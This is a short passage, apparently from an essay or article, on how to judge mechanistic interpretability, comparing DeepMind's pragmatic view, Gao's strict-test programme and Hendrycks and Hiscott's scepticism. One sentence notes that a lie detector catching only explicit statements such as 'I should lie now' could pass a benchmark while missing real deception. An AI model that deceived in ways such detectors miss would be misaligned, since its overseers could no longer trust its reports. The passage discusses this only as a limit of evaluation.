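Google DeepMind considers a method to have failed if simpler ones do as well on a task that matters. It would judge reverse engineering the same way, by practical results instead of by how closely its accounts match the network. A proxy task can also mislead. For example, a lie detector that only recognises statements such as "I should lie now" might score perfectly on a benchmark but miss real deception.

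Gao wants researchers to adopt increasingly strict tests of their explanations. Every current method scores zero on the strictest tests available, which Gao sees as room for progress rather than failure. Gao accepts that full understanding may be impossible, but doesn't name a result or a date that would show it. The ambitious programme could therefore go on for many years without a clear verdict, whereas a pragmatic project can fail within two weeks. The nearest thing to a milestone in Gao's essay is a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model. Hendrycks and Hiscott think the record already justifies assuming that mechanistic interpretability will not work out, though they would let some of the research continue.
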